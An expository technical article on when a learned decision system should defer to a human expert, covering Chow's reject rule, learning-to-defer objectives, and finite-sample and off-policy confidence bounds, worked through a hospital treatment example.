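# Uncertainty estimates for deciding when a learned system should defer to humans

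## Logged data and the decision to hand over to a person

In deferral, an automated system makes some decisions itself and hands the others to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes two settings. On online platforms, a program filters out posts that plainly break the rules, and human moderators screen the rest. In radiology, a model could read the clear chest X-rays and leave the others to a specialist. The share of decisions that the system hands over is its deferral rate. If the rate is too high, people spend time on cases the system would have got right, and if it is too low, the system decides cases it handles badly. To avoid both problems, the system needs to estimate how well its own choice will turn out in each case and how far off that estimate may be. Both estimates usually come from records of past decisions.

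### Records, policies and values

Logged data are records of past situations, the actions taken in them and the outcomes that followed, written as triples $(X_i, A_i, R_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. The logging policy, often called the behaviour policy, is the person, rule or program whose decisions produced the log. The propensity of an action is the probability that the logging policy chose it in a given situation. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses logs from tutoring software in which a program picked each student's questions, and the researchers had to estimate the program's propensities from its behaviour.

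Each record shows the outcome of only one action. A patient who received one drug, for example, has no recorded outcome under the other. This matters when estimating the value of a policy, which is the average outcome if that policy made all the decisions. We can estimate the value of the logging policy, which made the recorded decisions, by averaging the logged outcomes, but we have to infer the value of any other policy from records that a different decision-maker produced.

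Offline learning is learning a policy from logged data alone, without trying out actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes it from off-policy learning, which uses data from other policies but often collects more while learning, and from "batch" learning, which some authors use to mean offline learning and others to mean collecting data in rounds. People accept the restriction because experiments can cause harm. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that patients, students and customers are hard to simulate, so an algorithm that learns by trial and error would make its early mistakes on real people.

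Many decisions also come in sequences: a doctor treats, looks at the result and treats again. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (what there is to know about the situation at each step), actions, a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action, and rewards, which are numbers that score each step. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, $H$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward,

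$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $H=1$ the process shrinks to one choice and its outcome, a set-up with the name "contextual bandit". The tutoring study uses this one-step version, so its policies aim at the immediate reward and not at what a student learns in the long run.

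### Independent records and independent trajectories

Most guarantees that researchers prove about logged data assume that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none influences another. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) makes the typical assumptions that the patients' characteristics are i.i.d. draws, that the logging policy stays the same for every record, and that the analyst knows the policy's propensities.

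The amount of information in logged data depends heavily on what counts as one record. A hospital ward's table of 400 rows could describe 400 patients who came once, or 40 patients who came ten times each. In the second case, the rows for one patient share that patient's constitution, habits and earlier treatment. The table then holds only as much information as 40 independent observations if those shared causes fully determine the outcome, and nearly as much as 400 if they matter only a little.

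Jiang and Xie use both conventions. They first treat whole trajectories as the independent units, so $n$ counts patients. Later they split the trajectories into single steps (state, action, reward, next state) and treat the steps as i.i.d. They call this a standard simplification, because a full analysis would have to account for the dependence between steps of the same trajectory. Readers should therefore check whether the $n$ in a bound counts trajectories or steps.

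Even whole trajectories can depend on each other, for instance when doctors change what they prescribe after seeing how earlier patients fared. Some systems, such as agents that use language models to plan and act over many steps, produce almost only dependent data. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that the i.i.d. assumption generally fails for these agents because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output, so errors cluster.

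### Where the decision can go instead

Researchers use "defer", "abstain" and "reject" loosely for several arrangements. These differ in what happens to a case after the system declines to decide it, and therefore in how useful declining is.

When a system defers to a person, the result depends on how good that person is at that particular case. If the same person made the logged decisions, the log already contains their track record. Otherwise someone has to collect it, so Mozannar and Sontag assume a separate sample of the expert's answers on cases with known labels.

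Fallback on current practice requires no new judgement, because the system applies the standard treatment, or whatever rule was in force before, wherever it lacks good grounds to depart from it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places this approach under "safe policy improvement", the search for a policy that beats a trusted baseline with high probability. One family of methods keeps the baseline where confidence in the learned policy is low. Fallback is the option whose value is easiest to estimate, provided that current practice produced the log.

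Sawarni and colleagues' own framework uses abstention with a fixed reward. Their policies choose between treatment, no treatment and a third symbol, "*", which earns the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus $p$:

$$\text{reward for abstaining}=\frac{Y(1)+Y(0)}{2}+p .$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without. If 60% of patients recover untreated and 70% recover with treatment, abstaining is valued at the average, 65%, plus the bonus $p$, so it beats treating only if $p$ exceeds five points. In general, abstaining is better when the true difference between the two options is smaller than $2p$. The bonus makes the mathematics tractable, but it doesn't depend on how skilled the person taking over is.

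Escalation to a stronger model has the same form as deferral to a person. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines experts as functions that return predictions, so an expert can be a model or a person. Handing a case to expert $j$ adds $\beta_j$ to the loss, plus a further $\alpha_j$ if that expert errs. The two differ in practice because a developer can run the stronger model on thousands of old cases to measure its errors, while few doctors would agree to review that many. The stronger model may also have learned from the same log as the original system and have the same gaps.

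All four differ from AI assistance, which Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. In AI assistance, a human makes every decision and the model only advises, so the system has no decisions to hand over.

### Chow's rule

The classical rule for abstaining is the work of C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who derived it in the 1950s for machines that read characters. Chow worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection $t$, whoever then deals with the case (Chow had rescanning or manual inspection in mind). If the likeliest class for a pattern $x$ has probability $m(x)$, then answering costs $1-m(x)$ on average, and the machine should reject whenever

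$$1-m(x)>t .$$

No other scheme can do better, because total cost is an average over patterns and the rule picks the option with the lower cost for each pattern. If a correct answer, an error and a rejection have costs $W_c$, $W_e$ and $W_r$ instead of 0, 1 and $t$, the threshold becomes $t=(W_r-W_c)/(W_e-W_c)$, which rescales the rejection cost so that a correct answer has cost 0 and an error has cost 1. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the same rule for any loss function, that the classifier should abstain when the expected loss of the best available answer, given the case, exceeds the cost of abstaining.

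In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common. Patterns from the first are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and patterns from the second between 0.5 and 2.5. Three-eighths of all patterns fall in the overlap, between 0.5 and 1, and two-thirds of those belong to the first class. A machine that always answers, choosing the first class in the overlap, is wrong on one pattern in eight. A machine that rejects every pattern in the overlap is never wrong, but for each error it avoids, it also rejects two patterns it would have classified correctly. Rejection is therefore worthwhile here only if rejecting a pattern is less than a third as bad as making an error.

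Often nobody can measure the harm of abstaining in the same units as the harm of an error, for example by saying how many misread X-rays an hour of a radiologist's time is worth. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways around this. One fixes the highest tolerable loss on the cases the system keeps, then lets it keep as many as possible. The other fixes the share of cases the system must keep, then minimises the loss on them. Both have the same solution as Chow's version, except that the threshold may be in a different place. The system ranks cases by expected loss, keeps those below the threshold and abstains on those above it. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, a lottery decides which of them to keep.

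A predictor's expected loss on a given case cannot be observed directly, because each past case shows only one result, right or wrong. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, show that ordinary regression can estimate it. A second model is fitted to the trained predictor's losses on a set of labelled cases and learns to predict the loss from the features of each case. The system defers when the predicted loss exceeds the threshold.

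### Comparing the system with a real expert

Chow's rule has one fixed price for every rejected case. Real experts are good at some cases and poor at others, and Mozannar and Sontag put this into the objective. Their system has two parts, a classifier $h$ that gives answers and a rejector $r$ that chooses who answers. With $y$ for the truth and $m$ for the expert's answer, the expected loss of the whole is

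$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big].$$

The first term applies when the classifier answers and the second when the expert does. If the expert's loss $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ is a constant, Chow's problem comes back as a special case. If instead each error costs 1 and each question to the expert costs an extra $c(x)$, then choosing the cheaper option case by case gives the rule

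$$\text{defer when}\quad \Pr(h(x)\neq y\mid x)\;>\;\Pr(m\neq y\mid x)+c(x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when asking the expert carries no penalty, the best system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

The case a system is most uncertain about is not necessarily the one it should defer to a person. In a hypothetical example with two diagnoses, asking a person is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than two percentage points.

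| Case | System's expected error | Doctor's expected error | Cost of deferring, with the asking cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure rash | 40% | 45% | 47% | System decides |
| Hairline fracture | 10% | 3% | 5% | Doctor decides |

The system should keep the rash and hand over the fracture, even though it is four times as likely to be wrong about the rash. Chow's rule with a fixed error threshold of 20% would do the reverse and do worse on both, by seven points on the rash and five on the fracture. When doctors have time for only a few cases, the system should likewise send those where the doctor improves on it most, which may be quite different from those where it is least sure.

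Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, explain that a person can beat a good statistical model by having information the model lacks. Nobody using only the recorded features can do better than a predictor that gets every probability exactly right, but a doctor who has treated a patient for years has seen things that are not in the file. A model trained on few records also falls well short of that ideal predictor, which gives the doctor a second way to beat it. But the doctor's extra information makes it harder to decide when to defer. Among patients whose files look identical, the system can at best learn how often the doctor is right on average, not which patients the doctor has noticed something about. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector, which decides when to defer, has to be accurate enough to identify where each party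 is better, and they conclude that this becomes unattainable when the human relies on information the system cannot observe.

The comparison also affects what the classifier should learn. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, it will probably end up with a line that separates the classes in neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, the rejector can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can learn to handle the smaller group well.

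Experts' reliability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the expert's fixed reliability with one that depends on time, $\alpha_t(x)$, and leaves the rest of the deferral rule unchanged. A doctor's error rate from last year's log is then only an estimate of today's rate, so the rule compares an estimate for the system with an estimate for the doctor.

### Chance, and what more records would remove

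Two patients can have the same predicted chance of recovery based on very different amounts of data. For example, the log might contain 10,000 patients similar to the first, of whom half recovered, but only two similar to the second, of whom one recovered. Both estimates are 50%. More records could change the second estimate to almost any value but would hardly change the first, because the remaining uncertainty there comes from chance in the patient's outcome. Researchers call uncertainty that more data could reduce epistemic, and the rest aleatoric. Chow's rule treats the two patients alike when a system applies it to estimated probabilities.

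If the system defers on the first patient, a doctor can help only by noticing something that the file leaves out. But a doctor who has seen fifty patients like the second one at another hospital can draw on cases that the log lacks.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman emphasize in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the case is described. Adding a blood test to the file may split the 10,000 patients into groups with quite different prospects, so that some of what looked like chance becomes predictable. But each group is smaller, which makes its estimate less reliable. More detail therefore tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

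Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a case where the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more records would remove, fails. All the data come from region 0, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. In region 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit that has no effect in region 0. Someone predicting the outcome in region 1 is entirely uncertain, and no amount of data from region 0 will help. But the uncertainty isn't due to chance, because a single observation from region 1 would remove it. (In a noisy version it takes several, and the uncertainty shrinks geometrically with their number.) Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of collecting data, and distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

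The construction is artificial, but logs come close to it very often, because the logging policy determines which regions have any data. If a hospital never gives a certain drug to patients with kidney disease, another ten years of its records will contain nothing about how they respond to it. If it does so once in a thousand cases, the records are barely more informative. Young shows that when only a share $\eta$ of the data comes from the informative region, $n$ records provide essentially no information until $n$ is of the order of $1/\eta$, here about a thousand. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on its support, the number of relevant records for the situation and action in question, and the total size of the log can be a poor guide to that.

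### Two treatments

Suppose a hospital has 420 records of one type of patient. Of these patients, 400 received treatment A, the current practice, and 280 of them (70%) recovered. The other 20 received treatment B, and 17 of them (85%) recovered. The propensity of B in the log was therefore a little under 5%. Should the system recommend B for a new patient of this type, or leave the decision to the doctor?

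Suppose the doctor would stay with A, so that deferring is worth about 70% minus a penalty for asking. B's fifteen-point lead over A comes from only three of its 20 patients, though the system should recommend B if the rates are taken at face value. If three of the 17 who recovered under B had not, its rate would also be 70%, whereas three more or fewer recoveries under A would change its rate by less than one point. The doctor might also choose something other than A for this patient, having seen something that is not in the file.

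To settle the question, the system needs an allowance for how far below 85% B's true recovery rate could lie, and the probability that this allowance is too small. Finite-sample bounds provide these numbers. The allowance has to be in recovery points so that it can be compared with the doctor's results and the cost of asking. It should be based on the 20 records behind B, not the 420 in the log, and it should shrink as records of B accumulate, unlike the chance that a given patient fails to recover. It also has to hold for the way these 20 records actually came about, even if they were not independent or doctors reserved B for patients who were likely to recover anyway.

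## Finite-sample bounds on how well an action or policy will do

Treatment B has an observed recovery rate of 85%. A lower confidence bound on its true rate is 85% minus a margin for chance, and the true rate lies above this bound with a stated probability. The bound is a finite-sample bound if that probability holds for the number of records the hospital has, here 20, and not only as the number of records approaches infinity. The simplest such bound requires independent records and outcomes between 0 and 1.

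### Hoeffding's inequality

Each recovery counts as 1 and each failure to recover as 0. Let $\mu$ be B's true recovery rate, $\bar R$ the average of $n$ recorded outcomes and $\varepsilon$ the allowance. The lower bound $\bar R-\varepsilon$ is wrong only if, by chance, $\bar R$ is more than $\varepsilon$ above $\mu$. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an upper bound on the probability of that event.

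The derivation starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average $m$ reaches $a$ or more with probability at most $m/a$. Deviations from the average can be negative, so the proof applies the inequality to their exponential instead. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$\Pr(\bar R-\mu\ge\varepsilon)=\Pr\left(e^{\lambda\sum_i(R_i-\mu)}\ge e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}\right)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda\sum_i(R_i-\mu)}\right].$$

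The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per record. Because the records are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(R_i-\mu)}]$. (No other step needs independence.) Each of these factors is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The reason is that the factor's logarithm starts at zero with zero slope, and its curvature is the variance of a quantity confined to the range from 0 to 1, which cannot exceed 1/4. The whole right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$. The choice $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ makes this as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to the failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

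$$\mu\;\ge\;\bar R-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and 20 records of B, the allowance is 0.274 and the lower bound is about 0.58. That is well below A's 70%, so the system should defer. If the hospital had 200 records of B with the same recovery rate, the allowance would shrink to 0.087 and the lower bound would rise to 0.763. A's rate is uncertain too, and the same formula with a plus sign gives an upper bound of 0.761 from its 400 records. B's lower bound would still exceed this by a fraction of a percentage point, so the system could act. Each bound may fail with probability 5%, so the comparison is guaranteed to be correct only with probability 90%.

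Halving the allowance takes four times as many records, but cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.5% increases the allowance by only a third.

### Bounds that must hold together

A hospital will want bounds for many kinds of patient and several treatments. If it computes 1,000 of them, each with a 5% chance of failing, dozens could be wrong. The union bound is the standard remedy. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so giving each bound a failure probability of $\delta/1000$ ensures that all 1,000 hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives the general form, in which $\ln(N/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ for $N$ bounds.

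| Records of B | Bounds that must hold together | Lower bound for B | Upper bound for A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One per treatment | 0.576 | 0.761 | Defer |
| 200 | One per treatment | 0.763 | 0.761 | Act |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.811 | Defer |

With 1,000 situation-action pairs, B's lower bound drops to 0.69, below even A's observed rate. The second and third rows use the same log, so the drop comes entirely from the stricter guarantee.

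Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. A system that searches a log for the treatment with the best record may likewise choose one that did well by luck. Seldin adds that counting the candidates can overstate this risk, because similar candidates tend to be lucky together, while the union bound adds up their failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped.

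### When outcomes vary little

Hoeffding's allowance is the same for a treatment that cures half of its patients and one that cures 99%, although the second rate is much easier to pin down. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance $V_n$ of the recorded outcomes:

$$\mu\;\ge\;\bar R-\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The first allowance depends on how much the outcomes vary. The second depends on the range of possible outcomes and shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from a union bound. Because the variance is also estimated, the proof splits $\delta$ between an error in the average and an error in the variance.

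For B, the two terms add up to 0.112 with 200 records, which is larger than Hoeffding's 0.087. With 2,000 records they add up to 0.026, slightly smaller than Hoeffding's 0.027. At a recovery rate of 85%, outcomes vary too much for the allowance ever to be more than about a fifth smaller than Hoeffding's, however long the log. If 99% of 2,000 patients recovered, though, the allowance would be 0.010, compared with Hoeffding's 0.027. The empirical Bernstein bound is therefore most useful when failures are rare and the log is long. With 20 records it is nearly worthless, since B's lower bound would be 0.17.

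### From one treatment to a whole policy

The bounds so far use only the patients who received B. A policy may give different treatments to different patients, often several in a row, and few logged patients will have received exactly what a new policy would have chosen. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one, because the log needs to cover only the treatments that policy would choose and the patient conditions it would encounter.

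The standard tool is importance weighting. It multiplies each logged outcome by the ratio of the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would choose the logged action to the probability that the logging policy $\pi_b$ chose it:

$$W_i=\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_b(A_i\mid X_i)},\qquad \hat v(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_iR_i .$$

Actions that the new policy favours more than the logging policy did get more weight. The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take. For a policy that gives everyone B, each record of B has a weight of 21, because B's propensity was 20/420, and each record of A has a weight of 0. The estimate is $17\times21/420$, which is 85% again.

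But the bound gets much worse. A weighted outcome can be as large as 21, and Hoeffding's allowance grows in proportion to the range. Over 420 records, the allowance is 1.25, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. It is also more than four times the 0.274 obtained using only the 20 patients who received B.

When a policy makes $H$ decisions in a row, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step. If each ratio can reach $\rho$, the product can reach $\rho^H$. Suppose doctors chose between two drugs by a coin toss on each of ten days, and the new policy prescribes one particular drug each day. The ratio is 2 on days when the doctor happened to choose that drug and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory has a weight of either $2^{10}=1{,}024$ or 0. With 10,000 trajectories and a total reward between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's allowance is

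$$1024\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}}\approx 12.5 ,$$

so the lower bound is far below zero, where the true value could never be anyway. An allowance of 0.05 would take about 630 million trajectories, and each further day would quadruple that number. The empirical Bernstein bound doesn't rescue the example either, since its range term alone is 0.88. The underlying trouble is that only about ten of the 10,000 patients received the right drug on all ten days.

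Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the variance with a model of the outcomes. For a single decision their starting point is the estimator

$$\hat V(x)+W\,\big(r-\hat R(x,a)\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the model's prediction for the logged action and $\hat V$ its prediction for the new policy. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error, so a good model leaves little to multiply, and the estimate remains right on average even if the model is poor. They extend this to sequences by applying it at every step. But a perfect model cannot remove the chance in the outcomes themselves, and the weights magnify that too.

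A sequence of decisions is easier to handle when today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation, because each decision is then a separate one-step problem. *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who types unrelated queries into a search engine. Its method estimates how much each action shifts the next situation and carries uncertainty back from later steps only to that extent.

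### Cutting off the largest weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to remove the largest possible weight from the bound. They replace every weighted return $X_i$ (the trajectory's total reward times its weight) with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ for some threshold $c$. Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the average of the $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on the true value. With one threshold for all trajectories, their bound becomes

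$$v(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V_n(Y)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

which is the empirical Bernstein bound with $c$ in place of the full range. A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one throws away too much of the average. The threshold must not depend on the returns that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on one-twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a "safety certificate", as distinct from a symmetric standard error: the trick works only for lower bounds, and only if the user handles the threshold and confidence level as the theorem requires.

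They tried the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. From 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each, the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The 95% lower bounds from the same data were:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
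| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest observed return) | 0.055 |
| Truncated returns | 0.154 |

Only the last two are informative, since the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. The best threshold was around 100, which cut off a few extreme returns so that the bound didn't have to allow for a return of a billion, which never occurred.

Their other test used an online advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps and the proposed one about 0.086, a true improvement of about 12%. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy reached 0.077, just enough to establish an improvement at 95% confidence. With 5 million it was 0.0803. Even an improvement of this size therefore took millions of trajectories to confirm, which a site with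 several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect but a hospital ward cannot.

Thomas and colleagues prove that the lower bound remains valid even if the new policy would choose actions that the logging policy never took. No logged trajectory contains those actions, so their rewards count as zero in the weighted average. Because returns are scaled so that they are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, and a policy that relies heavily on untried actions is unlikely to pass.

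### Other ways to tighten the bound

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ gives the self-normalised estimate, $\sum_i W_iR_i/\sum_i W_i$. It always lies between the lowest and highest reward, whatever the weights. In the coin-toss example it is simply the average over the ten or so patients who received the right drugs. The number of records that effectively support it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

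which equals 20 for the policy that gives everyone B, as it should.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a finite-sample lower bound for this estimate, for single decisions in which exactly one action is right. The bound has no threshold, but it requires known propensities and a simulation to compute the variance term. They used it to pick the best of three policies, one of them ideal. In a synthetic problem with 5,000 records, picking the policy with the highest lower bound gave an average reward of 1.000, against 0.896 for picking by the doubly robust estimate alone, with no allowance for uncertainty. On eight real datasets, picking by the bound gave rewards of 0.90 or 0.91, against 0.21 to 0.91 for the doubly robust estimate. Ranking policies by lower bound thus helped a good deal,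 even though the bounds were loose. In another synthetic test, in which 10,000 records had an effective sample size of only 655, the lower bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions, at every $\delta$ they tried. A bound that never fails when 5% failures are allowed is lower than it has to be, so a system that relies on it will defer more often than it needs to.

Approximate methods aim for a failure rate of about $\delta$ instead of guaranteeing at most $\delta$. The most common is the bootstrap, which draws, say, 2,000 new datasets from the log at random with replacement, computes the estimate on each, and takes the value that 95% of the estimates exceed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares the bootstrap with the truncated bound and with a t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. On artificial data with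 a few very large values, as weighted returns tend to have, the truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap erred about 5% of the time at every sample size, while the t-test erred less than 5% of the time on small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. On the mountain car task, the paper's algorithm could justify a better policy from as few as 50 trajectories with the bootstrap, but needed 900 with the exact bound, or 400 with an extra step against overfitting. The paper calls algorithms that use the exact bound "safe" and those that use the bootstrap or t-test "semi-safe", because the latter rely on a reasonable but false assumption.

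Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, reduce the data requirement further by fitting a model of how situations follow from actions and simulating the new policy in it. Their error rates were close to the permitted 5% or below it, except with extremely little data, such as two trajectories. When they deliberately chose a model of the wrong form, the bound settled at a value that was too low, which could only lead a user to pass up a better policy. But a wrong model could also make the bound too high, and no number of records would correct it. Still, if nobody knows the propensities behind a hospital's treatment decisions, importance weighting is impossible, and Hanna and colleagues note that a fitted model may then be the only way to get an interval.

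Tighter intervals still have weaker guarantees. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, describe importance-weighted bounds as often overly conservative, but the tighter intervals they propose are valid only in the limit of infinitely many trajectories. They also warn against resampling single steps instead of whole trajectories.

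An exact bound makes sense when a wrong approval would do serious harm and there is plenty of data. With only a few hundred trajectories, a system that uses an exact bound will usually defer every decision to humans, so the practical choice is between an approximate bound and no automation.

### What delta promises

A failure probability of 5% applies to datasets, not individual patients. If 100 hospitals with the same kinds of patients and the same treatments each computed a lower bound for B from their own 200 records, on average at most five would get a bound above B's true recovery rate. Each hospital's bound is either right or wrong for all its patients of this type until it computes a new one, and the hospital cannot tell which from its own records.

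A correct bound still gives no guarantee about the next patient's outcome, which depends on chance. Statements about individual outcomes require other tools, such as prediction sets.

The analyst also has to choose $\delta$ in advance. Kuzborskij and colleagues raised $\delta$ from 1% to 5% on two of the eight datasets because no method gave an informative bound at 1%. This does little harm, since the guarantee still holds, but with a failure probability of up to 5%. A hospital that kept raising $\delta$ until B passed would have no guarantee.

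If the system acts only where the bound looks good, the bound can be wrong in every case where it acts, even if it is rarely wrong overall. Suppose that A and B are equally good for all 1,000 types of patient, with a recovery rate of 70%, and that the hospital knows A's rate exactly. The system acts wherever B's lower bound exceeds 70%, which happens only where the bound is wrong. A $\delta$ of 5% allows 50 such types on average. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, so with 200 records of B for each type, the actual number would be about three. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes the general case, in which all true effects are zero and the analyst selects the intervals that exclude zero. None of the selected intervals then contains the true effect, whatever the coverage is overall.

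How much this matters depends on how often B really is better. If B is far better for 200 of the types and equal for the other 800, the system chooses B for those 200 and for up to 40 false alarms, so up to one in six of its switches from A to B would be unfounded. A false alarm does little harm here because B is as good as A, but if B were slightly worse, each one would harm patients.

The union bound solves the problem by making any false alarm unlikely, though *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) describes this correction as usually too conservative. In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a milder standard, the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of wrong intervals among those selected. Their procedure, explained in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), keeps this rate below $q$ when the analyst selects $R$ of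 $m$ independent estimates by giving each selected interval a failure probability of $Rq/m$. If the system selects 100 of the 1,000 types and $q$ is 5%, each interval gets a failure probability of 0.5%. The lower bound for B with 200 records is then 0.735, compared with 0.763 for the single bound and 0.693 for the union bound.

This controls only an average over the selected cases. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* warns that intervals for the top-ranked cases still miss the true value too often, while those for cases in the middle miss it less often than they should. This is a problem for deferral because the top-ranked cases are those where the system looks most certain to beat the doctor. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, in which intervals hold at the stated rate given that the analyst selected them,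 but reports that statisticians do not agree on which standard to require.

### Approving a policy once and bounding each decision

A hospital can use a lower bound to test a finished policy once and then let the policy decide every case, or it can compute a bound for each kind of case and have the system defer to a human wherever the bound is too low.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives an algorithm for approving a single policy. It searches one-fifth of the trajectories for a promising candidate and uses the other four-fifths to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value. If the bound is at least as high as a required minimum, such as the value of current practice, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The algorithm tests only one candidate, and Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two on the same data and accepting either could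 raise the probability of a wrong approval to $2\delta$. Keeping the search and test data separate matters for both the estimate and the bound, because a policy tuned on the test data will look better there than it is.

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, repeat the test in a loop. The system trains a policy on some data, tests it on fresh data with a bootstrap bound, and requests more training and test data if the policy fails. In two simulated tasks, the importance-weighted bound never showed that the learned policy had become better than the old one, while bounds that used a fitted model did, in one case by the fourth round. Each round needs new test data, but the researchers had too few records for that in their last experiment, on treating sepsis in intensive care. They reused one test set throughout and acknowledge the resulting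 multiple-testing problem. One of their three bounds, though not the importance-weighted one, ended up above the value of the doctors' decisions, but this result cannot count as a 95% guarantee because the test set was reused.

Approving one policy for all patients requires much less data than computing a separate bound for each type of patient. Suppose that each of 1,000 types has the log from the example, with 400 records of A and 20 of B, and that B's overall recovery rate is 85%. For the policy of giving everyone B, the importance-weighted Hoeffding bound over all 420,000 records has an allowance of 0.04, so the lower bound is 0.81 and the hospital could comfortably approve the policy. But a type with an 85% recovery rate in its own 20 records of B has a lower bound of only 0.58, so a system that needed a separate bound for each type would defer on it. To get 200 records of B for every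 type at the same propensity, the hospital would need a log of 4.2 million patients.

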